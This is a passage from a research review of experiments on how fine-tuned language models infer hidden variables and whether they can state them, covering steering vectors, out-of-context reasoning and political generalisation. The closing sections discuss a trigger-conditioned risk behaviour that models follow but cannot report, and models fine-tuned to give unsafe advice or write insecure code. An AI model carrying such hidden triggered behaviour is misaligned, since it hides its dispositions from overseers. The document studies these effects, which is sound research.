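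Morris and Plunkett know of only one experiment that avoids causal bypassing. In it, Lindsey added a vector for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. The best models did so about 20% of the time. Since the concept has nothing to do with injection, the vector seems unlikely to produce the answer "yes" directly. A commenter under the post objects that the vector might make the model more likely to talk about capital letters, and that answering "yes" would let it do so. According to the same discussion, Lindsey then changed the prompt so that the model could talk about a concept of its choice even if it answered "no", and got similar results.

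For more direct evidence about the condo task, Atkinson and colleagues examined what changes inside Qwen3-32B, an open model, when it is trained on the choices of 100 characters. The model learned to follow the preferences long before it could state them. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the target weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

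This delay counts against the simplest version of the side-effect account, in which the same updates teach the choices and the matching reports together, but it doesn't rule out a side effect that takes longer to develop. The delay also didn't appear in Gemma 4 31B, another open model, where the reports either improved along with the choices or stayed poor.

Where a model stores its preferences also seems to affect how well it can report them. When the researchers removed the fine-tuned additions to Qwen3-32B layer by layer, the model that reported its preferences accurately was affected five or six layers earlier than the one that reported them inaccurately. In the 40-layer Qwen3-14B, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers produced much better reports than training all of them. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that models can describe a preference only if they store it early enough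 for later layers to put it into words. This could also help explain why Gemma 3 12B described hidden functions better after training only a single early or middle layer.

To test whether choices and reports have a common source, the researchers trained 32 pairs of small LoRA adapters, with each pair learning one new character. They built one adapter in each pair on the Qwen model from step 1,000 and the other on the model from step 3,000. They then used attribution patching, which estimates how much each part of a network contributes to an output, to compare the parts that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation, the average was 0.34 for the models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others.

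Direct interventions supported the same conclusion. The researchers switched on only the weight matrices that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the model's behaviour on the other task returned. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share.

This is the best evidence so far that some accurate reports depend on what drives the choices, but it is confounded. All the accurate reporters were built on the later model and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier model, so the extra training may explain part of the difference. Across 100 characters within the earlier model, the overlap correlated with accuracy at only 0.20, and the confidence interval barely excluded zero.

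A common source for the model's choices and descriptions also wouldn't show that the model was introspecting on its own preferences. A model that stores "Macbeth likes high ceilings" as a fact about Macbeth will use it both to choose for him and to describe his tastes. It would likewise use a stored link between City 50337 and Paris for different tasks, and that wouldn't be introspection.

### Stated reasons without preference training

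In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) studied how well models can explain choices without being trained on particular preferences. They tested four models from the GPT-5, Qwen3 and Ministral families, each with and without extended reasoning. In one set of problems, a model had to choose between two drugs to improve patients' outcomes over five years. Each drug was described as low, medium or high in efficacy, safety, adherence and durability. Other sets covered public policies and software. Each option was better than the other in at least one respect, so every choice involved a trade-off.

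The researchers fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices on 400 problems and tested it on another 100. The regressions predicted 80.4% of those choices correctly, so the models were weighing the attributes fairly consistently. For each choice, the regression also identified the *revealed driver*, the attribute that most favoured the predicted option. When asked to name the most important attribute, the models named the revealed driver 61.0% of the time. When they instead scored every attribute separately, a task closer to the question about Macbeth's condos, the agreement was 61.3%.

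The 61% average is only a little better than naming any plausible reason. Chance agreement is higher than one in four because an option often has only one or two advantages to name. If the researchers drew the levels evenly, a model that picked at random among the advantages of its chosen option would agree with the regression roughly 55% of the time. The practical ceiling is near 80% rather than 100%, because when the regression predicts the wrong option, its driver favours that option, and a model that gives a reason for its actual choice cannot match it.

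However, scores varied widely around the average. GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning scored 85% on the policy problems, close to the most it could achieve, while GPT-5-nano without extended reasoning scored only 37% on software.

Some of the disagreement comes from close calls, where two attributes contribute almost equally. When Freedman and Toni matched the driver to the model's actual choice, disagreement was 42% in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest and 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. But some of the errors matter. In 314 cases where the attribute the model named differed from the regression's, removing the regression's attribute from the problem changed the choice 59% of the time, while removing the model's changed it 36% of the time.

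These percentages can't be compared directly with the correlations in the condo study, which cover all five weights rather than only the most important one. The closest comparison is the third condo experiment before any training on reports, where GPT-4o's descriptions of its untrained preferences correlated at 0.46 with its choices. In both studies, the models could partly explain their choices, but fitting a regression to the choices was a better way to learn what drove them.

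## Sports teams and coincidental associations: when the expected inference fails

In the condo experiments, the hidden preferences determined every choice in the training data. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) tested whether a model would infer something much more loosely connected to its training examples. Terry trained one model to like sports teams from the American South and another to like teams from coastal states. He predicted that the models would adopt the politics of their teams' regions, but they did not.

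### Two models with regional loyalties

Both models started as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open chat model. Every training example pairs the question "What's your favorite sports team?" with the name of a team. The Southern dataset has 99 answers and the coastal one has 98. The answers include professional and college teams, and a college's football, basketball and baseball teams count separately. Each model went through its dataset four times.

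Terry fixed nine test questions in advance. Eight asked the model to rate its support from 0 to 9, each for a different item: gay marriage, abortion, immigration, social welfare, the Second Amendment right to bear arms, the immigration enforcement agency ICE, and each of the two main parties. The ninth asked how big a problem climate change is. The model had to reply with a single digit, and Terry compared the probabilities of its five most likely replies.

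The original model put over 95% of its probability on one digit for eight of the nine questions. The fine-tuned models spread their probability more widely, and on some questions their typical answer moved by several points. Both often rated ICE at 0, while the original gave 5. Both occasionally rated gay marriage at 1, while the original was almost certain to give 9.

But the two models answered most questions similarly, and neither had a clear partisan lean. Both supported the Second Amendment more than the original model did, which is a conservative shift, yet both also supported abortion.

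### Asking for reasons

Terry then asked the models to explain their most unusual ratings. He put the rating into the conversation as if the model had just given it, asked why it had chosen that number, and collected 50 replies for each rating. The original Qwen model sorted the replies into five categories: justifications, reversals, contradictions, non-answers and incoherent text.

All five appeared. When asked about a rating of 1 for gay marriage, the Southern model sometimes defended the rating, sometimes said "My response should have been a 9", and sometimes called marriage equality a basic human right. The coastal model was less coherent overall, and one of its explanations for a 9 on abortion was about anxiety and taco ingredients.

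If a model gives a 1 only occasionally and then rejects that rating when asked to explain it, the reversal may accurately reflect its usual view rather than confusion. Terry asked the original model to explain only its typical answers, so we don't know how it would have responded to a 1 for gay marriage, a rating it had never chosen. The fine-tuned models also had trouble explaining ordinary ratings, such as a 9 for gay marriage, which the original almost always justified, and this is better evidence of confusion.

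### Why the two models have to be compared with each other

If Terry had trained only the Southern model, its increased support for the Second Amendment would have looked like the conservatism he predicted. If he had trained only the coastal model, its zeros for ICE would have looked like the predicted liberalism. But both models showed both changes, so neither change is evidence of an effect of region.

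In symbols, let b be the original model's rating on some question, g the effect of fine-tuning on any list of favourite teams, and r the effect of the particular region. Then

Southern rating = b + g + r_S

coastal rating = b + g + r_C

Comparing the Southern model with the original gives g + r_S, which could be large even if r_S is zero. Subtracting one fine-tuned model from the other gives r_S − r_C, because g cancels. The risk experiments likewise compared models trained on risky choices with models trained on safe ones.

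This contrast can't detect an inference that both models made. If both inferred that the speaker is a keen American sports fan, for example, that inference would be part of g and would also cancel out. A third model, trained on favourite colours or European football clubs, could reveal it. Terry also trained only one model on each dataset, so the results don't show how much two models trained on the *same* teams would differ. That variation could hide a small regional effect.

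The two regions may also overlap. Florida, Georgia and the Carolinas are both Southern and coastal, and the paper doesn't explain which dataset their teams belong to. If those teams are in both datasets, the two models shared some training data, which would make them more alike.

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each version. On most other topics, including criminal justice and the environment, the model trained on right-leaning answers moved right and the one trained on left-leaning answers moved left. Answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

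Their results also show that the original model can be a misleading reference point. The model trained on *balanced* answers ended up to the right of the original. In another test, a judge model scored how extreme the answers were, from 0 to 1, on 85 prompts about hard-right views and 85 about hard-left views.

| Model | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
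| Trained on right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Trained on left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Compared with the original, the left-leaning model clearly moved left, since its score rose by 0.26 on hard-left prompts and only 0.08 on hard-right ones. The right-leaning model's score rose by about the same amount on both kinds of prompt, so its rightward lean shows only in comparison with the left-leaning model. It scored 0.11 higher than that model on hard-right prompts and 0.06 lower on hard-left ones. Both models became more extreme overall, which many of the prompts encouraged.

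Graham and colleagues cite Terry as showing that fine-tuning on sports team preferences shifts political beliefs. The citation is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the beliefs shifted toward the politics associated with the teams.

### What the team names could have taught

There are two things to explain: why both models moved away from the original, and why they didn't move apart.

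The shared movement may come from the model learning to voice opinions at all. The original model usually denies having any, and it tends to begin explanations of its ratings by stating that it is an AI without personal views. Fine-tuning then trained it on about a hundred blunt answers to a question of taste. Terry thinks this may have caused much of the result, and it would explain why ratings of ICE moved away from the midpoint. It is a less convincing explanation for gay marriage, because the original model already gave an emphatic rating, and becoming more opinionated shouldn't turn a 9 into a 1.

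Lost coherence, which Terry also suggests, fits those answers better. A model that has become partly incoherent will spread its probability over more digits and then struggle to justify them. The training task may have encouraged this spread directly, because it pairs a single question with 98 or 99 different answers, so the best possible prediction gives each team a probability of about 1%. A model that learns to spread its probability so widely on one short question may do the same on others. Nobody has tested this, but it would affect both models equally.

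Too little data is a weaker explanation for the lack of a regional difference. Graham and colleagues produced opposite political shifts with answers to only 100 questions about music, written as either a conservative, working-class country fan or a progressive listener who prefers pop, indie and hip-hop. However, they used a different model, GPT-4.1, and their full conversational answers revealed far more about the speaker than a bare team name does. When they contrasted a snobbish love of classical music with a taste for everything, the political shifts were less consistent, and the classical model even moved left on the environment. They point out that a snobbish music professor is not obviously right-wing.

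The most persuasive explanation for the missing difference is that a preference for Southern teams accounts for all the Southern data without any assumption about politics. If 60% of people who favour Southern teams are conservative, then someone who learns that a speaker favours Southern teams should put the chance that the speaker is conservative at 60%. Hearing the speaker name more Southern teams shouldn't raise that estimate, because a liberal who favours Southern teams would name them too. The whole dataset therefore provides little more evidence about the speaker's politics than one example does.

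The dataset also doesn't look like what a real fan would say, because nobody has 99 favourite teams, many of them rivals. The answers are more like random draws from a list, which a person of any politics could make.

The link between sports teams and politics is loose. *Do Sports and Politics Mix?* (2020) analysed the Twitter followers of basketball and football teams and presidential candidates. Fans' preferences followed their state's politics overall, but they differed between teams in the same state, and a large share of the politically engaged fans in both leagues leaned Democratic. Language models can pick up such links. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) found that ChatGPT's refusals for declared Dallas Cowboys fans followed much the same pattern as its refusals for declared conservatives. Across all the football teams, refusal patterns correlated moderately with the fan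 base's actual conservatism.

That was a different model, and it was responding to a user's loyalties instead of adopting them. A quick way to test Qwen would be to put a few of the Southern answers in the original model's prompt and ask the nine questions. Graham and colleagues did this with five examples at a time and found that the results usually predicted which way fine-tuning would push the model. If Qwen's ratings didn't change, it probably has no strong link between teams and politics for fine-tuning to bring out. The distance between the training topics and the test questions may also matter. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that when researchers trained models on liberal or conservative conversations, the ideological shift shrank as this distance grew.

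The data never favoured the predicted answer here, so this failure differs from the Ankara error, in which the data ruled out the model's answer.

### Learning links that mean nothing

Models can also form associations that nobody intended. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that the same process leads models to draw both sound and false conclusions from new facts. They call this process out-of-context reasoning, by which they mean that a model learns that two facts go together and supplies the second when it has seen only the first. This is simpler than inferring a latent from scattered examples.

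The experiment uses 100 fictional people in five groups of 20. Everyone in a group shares a fact, such as living in Paris, and an implication, such as speaking French. The training data include the fact for all 20 people in each group but the implication for only four. The test is whether the model assigns the right implication to the other 16.

One version uses real pairs of city and language, and another scrambles them, so that people in Paris might speak Mandarin. Three more versions pair things with no causal connection, such as country of birth and programming language. To score a model, the researchers ranked ten candidate answers (the five facts and five implications) by probability and recorded the rank of the correct one, with 0 as the top. A model that ranked the five languages first, but in random order, would average 2.

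| Model | City and true language | City and scrambled language | Country and code | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

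The near-perfect first column is weak evidence by itself, because the models knew before fine-tuning that Parisians speak French. In the other columns, which serve as the contrast, the average is below 2 in 17 of 20 cases, so the models usually did learn the arbitrary link, from only four people per group. A few of the 17, such as OLMo's 1.84 on colours, are too close to 2 to be strong evidence. The figures also somewhat overstate the models' performance, since Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates for each case and reported the one with the best test result.

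A repeat of the test used the names of 500 real people, ten birthplaces and ten sports, paired at random. The models' average ranks ranged from 0.68 to 3.30, compared with the 4.5 expected from guessing among the sports. Llama's result varied so much between runs that it is hard to interpret.

"Hallucination" may be too harsh a word. If birthplace and programming language were independent, with five equally likely languages, the chance that four people from one country would all use the same language is 1 in 125. The chance of this happening in all five countries is about 1 in 30 billion. A careful statistician who knew nothing else would also conclude that the two are correlated in this invented population. If the models made a mistake, it was giving too little weight to the background knowledge that birthplace doesn't determine which programming language people use. A harder test would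 include a few people who break the pattern.

### How a one-layer model makes the link

To explain the effect, Huang and colleagues studied a transformer with a single attention layer. Its input is a person s and a relation r, such as "speaks". Each possible answer a gets a score

W(a, s) + W(a, r)

where W is a table of numbers with a row for every answer and a column for every person and relation. The word "speaks" can raise the scores of all languages over all cities, but it raises them equally. To pick French for Raul, the model needs a higher number for French than for other languages in Raul's own column.

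Suppose Raul is one of the people whose language is missing from the training data, which includes only the fact that he lives in Paris. If every entry in W is a separate adjustable number, training raises his entry for Paris and lowers his entries for wrong answers. French and Japanese are equally wrong as answers to where he lives, so training lowers them by the same amount. The model fits its training data perfectly, but training gives it no basis for favoring French over Japanese as Raul's language.

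In a real transformer, W is the product of two matrices that training adjusts separately. The value matrix gives each person a vector, and the output matrix gives each answer a vector. The entry for French and Raul is large when their vectors point the same way.

Alice's training examples include both Paris and French. To predict both correctly, training moves the vectors for Paris and French towards Alice's, and therefore towards each other. When the model learns that Raul lives in Paris, his vector moves towards the one for Paris, which brings it closer to French as well. The model will then answer that Raul speaks French, although this was not in any training example. The process doesn't depend on what the words mean, so if Alice's examples also include coding in Java, the model will answer that Raul codes in Java too.

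The mathematical version of the argument concerns which solution training prefers when many fit the data. Here is a simplified case, with the unknown entry marked x:

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | x |

With separate entries, training favours the table with the smallest Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Here the norm is √(3 + x²), which is smallest at x = 0, so Raul's entry for French is zero.

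With two matrices, training favours the smallest *nuclear* norm, which adds up the strengths of the independent patterns in the table. For this table it equals

√(3 + x² + 2|x − 1|)

which is about 2.24 at x = 0 but only 2 at x = 1. At x = 1 the columns for Alice and Raul are identical, so one pattern describes the whole table. Leaving out Raul's French would require a second pattern just to record the exception.

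Huang and colleagues prove a general version for a model with fixed attention. Let m_train be the number of people per group with both facts in the training data, and m_test the number with only one. For the missing fact, the right answer's lead over any wrong one is at least

√(m_train / m_test)

or 1 if that is smaller, on a scale where trained facts have a lead of at least 1. With four people and 16, as in the experiment on larger models, the formula gives 0.5. With one and 100 it gives 0.1, which is small but still favours the right answer. This could explain why so few examples are enough.

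They also trained both kinds of one-layer model on 80 people in 20 groups of four. The training data included both facts for only one person in each group. Both models learned this data perfectly, but only the one with two matrices could fill in the missing facts.

The theory covers a one-layer model with simplified attention and no pretraining, so it can't explain why Gemma learned the scrambled languages so much better than Qwen did. It also doesn't predict that Terry's models would acquire regional politics. In the invented populations, the link had no exceptions, and the models had no prior information about the people. But Southern fans vary in their politics, and Qwen already had firm ratings on nearly all nine questions before anyone asked about its favourite team.

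A model inferring objectives may attribute a preference to a decision-maker only because others in the data had it. For example, if several condo buyers want a quiet street and some of their choices also show that they like high ceilings, a model could conclude that a new buyer who wants quiet must want high ceilings too. This error was unlikely with Plunkett and colleagues' data because they drew every weight at random and gave each character a different kind of purchase. Real customers' choices would not have these safeguards. Someone training a model on them could check for the error by training a second model on data that pairs the two preferences differently and seeing whether its description of the new buyer changes.

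## Does one capacity explain both? What the cases share and where they differ

Besides their subject matter, the experiments described so far differ in whether the training data gives the latent a name, what kind of evidence the data provides, whose latent it is and which abilities the researchers tested. The table compares them on these four points.

| Case | Name in the data? | Evidence | Whose latent | Abilities tested |
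|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden city | Yes, a code | Complementary | A place's | Following, stating, using |
| Biased coins | Yes | Complementary | An object's | Following, stating, using |
| Parity variables, functions | Yes | Complementary | A program's | Following, stating, using |
| Two unnamed functions | No | Mildly complementary | The task's | Following, stating, using |
| Condo preferences | Yes, a character's name | Complementary | The character's | Following, stating |
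| Risky or safe choices | No | Redundant | The model's | Following, stating |
| Risky only after a trigger | No | Partly complementary | The model's | Following, stating |
| Insecure code | No | Largely redundant | The model's | Stating |
| Word game | No | Partly complementary | The model's | Stating, using |

In every case where the evidence is strongly complementary, the latent has a name and belongs to something other than the model. When the latent is the model's own, it has no name, and a single example often nearly reveals it. Because these features vary together, test scores alone can't show which of them matters. Looking inside the models might help if the same process were found in both kinds of case.

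### Three hypotheses

One possibility is *shared inference*, in which the same general process during fine-tuning would infer the latent variable behind scattered examples, whether that is a city or the model's own objective. Success should then depend on the amount of evidence and how familiar the latent is, but not on whether it describes the world or the model itself. A change to the training method that stops a model from stating hidden cities should also stop it from stating its own objectives.

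The cases might instead have only a *shared vector* form. In each, fine-tuning would push the model's activations towards a concept it already had from pretraining. A single steering vector should then reproduce each case's result, but the vectors could differ between cases in content and act in different parts of the model. It should also be hard for the model to learn a latent that matches no existing concept, even with plenty of evidence.

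The third hypothesis, *habit and label*, covers only the model's own dispositions, so the Paris result would need a separate explanation. Under this hypothesis, training would instil a habit, such as picking the gamble, and as a side effect make matching words like "risky" more likely. Self-report should then work when one word sums up the habit but fail when the habit depends on a condition or on a mixture of preferences, even if the model's choices are still accurate.

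These hypotheses overlap. A steering vector could be the product of shared inference, or it could produce both a habit and its label, so finding a vector isn't enough to tell which is happening.

### From LoRA to a single vector

Wang and colleagues tested the cities, functions and risk tasks on the same model, Gemma 3 12B, so differences between models can't explain the different results across the tasks.

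The researchers started by applying LoRA to one layer at a time. Each layer of a language model contains a multilayer perceptron, which processes every token separately. They attached a rank-64 LoRA to the perceptron's last matrix, so it could only add to the perceptron's output.

They then looked at what it added. They recorded the addition at the last 20 tokens of a training example and at the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet before Trafalgar. To compare the resulting 40 vectors, they used cosine similarity, which for vectors u and v is

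(u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For almost all of the 780 pairs, its absolute value was close to 1, so the LoRA was adding vectors mostly along a single line. A rank-64 LoRA can add vectors in up to 64 independent directions, and if its outputs were spread evenly over those, the typical absolute value would be around 0.1.

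The absolute value hides the sign, so the LoRA may have pushed in opposite directions on different tokens, and by different amounts. The result shows that the LoRA's additions lie along one line, which is slightly weaker than showing that it adds a constant vector.

To test whether a constant vector would be enough, the researchers extracted one from the LoRA's outputs and added it to the original model. They either took the first principal component, the direction along which the outputs vary most, or scaled the outputs to equal length and averaged them. On the function 3x + 2, the extracted vectors roughly matched LoRA in early layers, but they varied more between runs and generalised less well.

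Finally, the researchers froze the whole model and trained only a steering vector on the original training examples, without LoRA. On cities, functions and risk, these vectors did as well as LoRA or better. A few thousand numbers were therefore enough to capture what Gemma had to learn from each dataset.

Based on this, they conjecture that the vector moves the model towards a concept it already had. The effect would then spread beyond the training task because the model's circuits already use that concept for many purposes.

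### How the vectors differ between tasks

The same form of change turned up in all three tasks, but the details differed.

| | Tokyo | 3x + 2 | Risk or safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best layer | 15 | 2 | 22 |
| Where the trained vector goes | Code name | Code name | Last token before the answer |
| LoRA on all layers | Almost no success | Almost no success | As good as the best single layer |
| Nearest words to the extracted vector | Unreadable | Unreadable | Often about risk or caution |

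The researchers chose the positions, so the second row is not a discovery about how models learn. But their choice does reflect a difference in the data, since the risk scenarios contain no code name that could carry the latent.

The position of each vector may help explain which layers work best for it. A vector at a code name changes what the name refers to, and later layers must still use that information, for example to multiply by 3 and add 2, so it makes sense for this vector to come early. A vector at the last token can favour risky options and the word "risky" almost directly, even late in the network. The risk vector may therefore have a simpler role, as one would expect for a habit and its label.

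Wang and colleagues read the vectors with the logit lens, which compares a vector with the model's output vocabulary. For a vector from a model trained on safe choices, the ten closest tokens included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" or "less" in several languages, as well as "clarinet". For the Tokyo vector, they included "teger", "URI" and "engender".

The Tokyo vector may have meaningful content that the logit lens misses. The logit lens tends to work better near the end of the network, where activations are closer to becoming words, and the Tokyo vector comes from an earlier layer. A vector can also affect the output through later layers without resembling any word itself.

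The results of all-layer training are better evidence against shared inference, because switching to it broke performance on two tasks but not on the third. But this difference might reflect only the overfitting that the researchers suspect all-layer training causes. When the risky option is always right in a dataset, a general push towards risk may be the easiest way to fit the data, however many layers training can change.

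The tests also seem to have used one hidden city or function per model, whereas Treutlein and colleagues hid five cities or 19 functions at once. A model with one hidden city can push everything towards Tokyo, which would explain why the LoRA added the same direction even to a passage about Nelson. But when there are five cities, the push has to depend on the code name, so a constant vector can't fully explain the original result.

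### Many vectors for the same function

If fine-tuning moves the model towards a concept it already has, an obvious vector for it to find is the model's activations for the real concept (such as London), recorded over many uses, minus its activations for the code name. Wang and colleagues call this the naive vector. It works well when added to the code name's activations in early layers.

But the vectors that training produced were usually very different from the naive vector. In the functions task, the learned vector for a function was no closer to that function's naive vector than to those of other functions. Retraining on the same function from different random starting points also produced dissimilar vectors.

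This complicates the shared-vector hypothesis, since there is evidently no single "3x + 2" direction that training has to produce. Several vectors might still activate the same concept if later layers respond to only part of each vector. Training started from a random vector and used no weight decay (a penalty that shrinks unneeded numbers), so components with no effect could have remained. The vectors might instead produce the right answers through different computations. Comparing the activations they produce several layers later could help distinguish these explanations, because vectors that activate the same concept should produce activations there that are more similar than the vectors themselves.

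### Separate vectors for risk and insecure code

Bozoukov and colleagues extended the vector tests to insecure code and the word game. They extracted one vector from each single-layer, rank-1 LoRA and trained another directly by maximising the probability of the desired answers in the training set. The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour.

| | Risk | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
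|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 LoRA | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Extracted vector | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Directly trained vector | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

In a rank-1 LoRA, A has one row and B has one column, so Ax is a single number and every addition BAx is a multiple of B. This makes the success of the extracted vectors less striking, because the additions had to lie on one line. Their success does show that the size of the addition doesn't need to change much with the input.

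The directly trained vectors are more informative, especially for the word game, where the target is the model's own and a single conversation may fit several candidate words. A vector could encode enough about the target for the model to name it or describe a situation where it would come up, but not necessarily enough for the model to play the game.

Bozoukov and colleagues then tested whether the vectors for different behaviours are similar. They trained separate copies of Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B on risky choices and on insecure code, obtained three vectors from each and compared them across tasks. The nine cosine similarities ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of self-awareness have independent representations.

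The cosines only weakly support that conclusion, because they aren't compared with cosines between vectors for the *same* behaviour. The Gemma experiments showed that two vectors for one function can be dissimilar, so two risk vectors might be too. There is a hint of this in the Qwen results, where one risk vector had a similarity of 0.02 with the B vector from the insecure-code LoRA and −0.27 with the vector extracted for the same behaviour, so those two code vectors can't point in the same direction. Also, not all nine values are negligible. Random directions in this model's 5,120-dimensional space would rarely have a cosine beyond ±0.05, although directions inside a trained model are not random.

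Another test removed from each risk vector the part that pointed along a code vector. The risk vectors still produced a risk-seeking self-description in 92% to 100% of answers. But if two vectors have a cosine of −0.27, removing the overlap leaves

√(1 − 0.27²) ≈ 0.96

of the original length, and the other pairs overlapped even less. A vector that has lost 4% of its length or less should be expected to keep working. The reverse test, on insecure code, gave scores of 82% to 87%.

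A transfer test avoids these problems because it measures the vectors' effects. Vectors trained on one behaviour produced a self-description matching the other behaviour in at most 22% of answers, so neither kind reliably produces accurate self-description across behaviours.

The transfer test is evidence against a single self-awareness feature, but not against shared inference. The same capacity could identify Paris from one dataset and Tokyo from another, and we wouldn't expect the Tokyo vector to make a model answer "Paris". Similarly, a capacity for inferring dispositions should produce one vector for risk and another for insecure code. Bozoukov and colleagues themselves suggest that models may adopt separate "self-aware personas" for different contexts.

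### What a vector cannot show about how training found it

Suppose someone trains one copy of a model on thousands of distances to City 50337 and another on many rewordings of the sentence "City 50337 is Paris". Adding a single vector at the code name might reproduce what either copy learned. Only the first copy had to infer the answer from scattered evidence, but it may not be possible to tell from the vector which copy it came from.

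Directly trained vectors tell us somewhat more, because they learned from the scattered examples while everything else in the model stayed fixed. Let Lᵢ(v) be the model's error on example i when the vector is v. Training changes v according to the gradient of the total error, which is a sum over the n examples:

∇L(v) = ∇L₁(v) + ∇L₂(v) + … + ∇Lₙ(v)

In the risk task, most terms push v in roughly the same direction, so almost any one of them would be enough alone. In the city task, a distance from Santiago pushes v towards every place in a band around the globe. A distance from Seoul pushes v towards a different band, and only the sum of these terms pushes v towards the right city in particular.

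So the same procedure runs in both tasks, but only the city task requires it to combine evidence. Calling this one capacity is fair if "capacity" means gradient descent acting on a model that already contains many concepts, but less fair if it means an ability to combine evidence.

A small experiment could measure how much each task depends on combining information across examples. Dunefsky and Cohan, cited by Wang and colleagues, trained steering vectors on a single example. A vector trained on one costly gamble may be enough for the model to call itself risk-seeking, but a vector trained on one distance to a hidden city should not be enough for the model to name the city. Plotting accuracy against the number of examples for both tasks would quantify this difference, which so far rests on an analysis of the datasets.

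The place where a vector works best may not reveal much about learning either. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice in one area, such as medicine, and measured how far this spread to others, such as do-it-yourself repairs. If p is the share of unsafe answers in the training area and q the share in the new one, then across many training runs

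Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. The slope β says how strongly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it.

The slope from medicine to repairs was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. If unsafe medical answers rose from 50% to 84% (one standard deviation), unsafe repair answers that started at 10% would rise to about 26% with the steeper slope and 18% with the shallower one. Training the later layers gave the lower slope in 48 of 50 comparisons, each for one model and one pair of areas.

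Steering did not follow this pattern. In the one model where Mukherjee and colleagues tested it, steering vectors produced the most unsafe advice when added to middle layers, and the slope did not consistently rise or fall with depth. They conclude that the layer where steering works best does not directly explain how the location of training controls generalisation.

The study involved unsafe advice and flattery, not hidden latents, and for flattery the depth of training made little difference. It is still a reason to be cautious about the best layers for Tokyo, 3x + 2 and risk. Intervening at those layers can produce the result, but ordinary fine-tuning changes every layer and might produce it somewhere else.

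### Combining evidence in new tokens

A direct way to study how training combines evidence is to let training change very little of the model. In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) added new tokens to two open models. They kept all the original weights fixed and trained only the new tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input.

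In one task, the tokens stand for items ordered from smallest to largest. The model trains on yes-or-no questions about whether one item is smaller than another. After learning that v₁ < v₂ and v₂ < v₃, it should answer that v₁ < v₃. The evidence is complementary because the answer requires both facts.

In the simplest version of the task, the researchers trained the models only on neighbouring pairs in which the first item was always smaller. This failed because Llama 3 8B learned to agree with everything. It scored 97% or more on distant pairs in the same order but only 1% when the items were reversed.

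Results improved with a more varied training set that also included reversed pairs. Llama's accuracy was 61% on pairs two steps apart and 90% on pairs eight or nine steps apart. This suggests that training had placed the items roughly along a line, where distant items are easier to tell apart. A model that worked through the chain one link at a time should have done worse on pairs farther apart. When averaged over ten runs, the items' embeddings formed a curve resembling the one for ordinary numbers in Llama. No such pattern was visible in single runs.

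A vector at a code name would have to do something similar in the city task. Many small updates adjust a few numbers until they fit a structure the model already has, such as a number line or a map of the world. The published version of the study, *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that the core reasoning happens during training, not when the model answers.

But the better scores are weaker evidence of combining than they seem. The more varied training set included the fact that v₁₀ is *not* smaller than v₁. Anyone who knows that the items are all different can conclude from this alone that v₁ is smaller than v₁₀, without using the items in between. A stricter test would exclude each distant pair from the training data in both orders.

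New embeddings also can't explain every case. Treutlein and colleagues speculated that their models learned something like an embedding for each code name, but thought it couldn't be quite that simple because, for one thing, the models recognised a name even when it was split into tokens differently. The risk task has no new token, so if the model needs to combine evidence there, it must attach the result to a kind of situation or to its idea of itself.

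### Following a rule without being able to report it

The risk task with a trigger is the best place to look for a gap between a habit and its label. Wang and colleagues trained a vector that they added to the last token whether or not the trigger was present. They were surprised that it could produce behaviour that depended on the trigger.

They suggest an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which one token takes in information from earlier ones. The last token has a query, each earlier token has a key and a value, and the last token receives the values of tokens whose keys match its query. The trained vector may change the query so that it matches the trigger's key. If the trigger's value happens to push towards risk, the model makes risky choices when the trigger is present and safe ones when it isn't.

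To check this, the researchers restored the original model's queries at the last token in every layer. The trigger then stopped working, which supports the explanation, though they describe the evidence as preliminary.

A vector like this redirects attention, and the conditional rule results from how the parts interact, so the vector doesn't have to represent the idea "I take risks when I see the trigger". This would explain why the model followed the rule almost perfectly but could not report having a trigger. It is also a reason not to simply equate a vector with a concept that the model can put into words.

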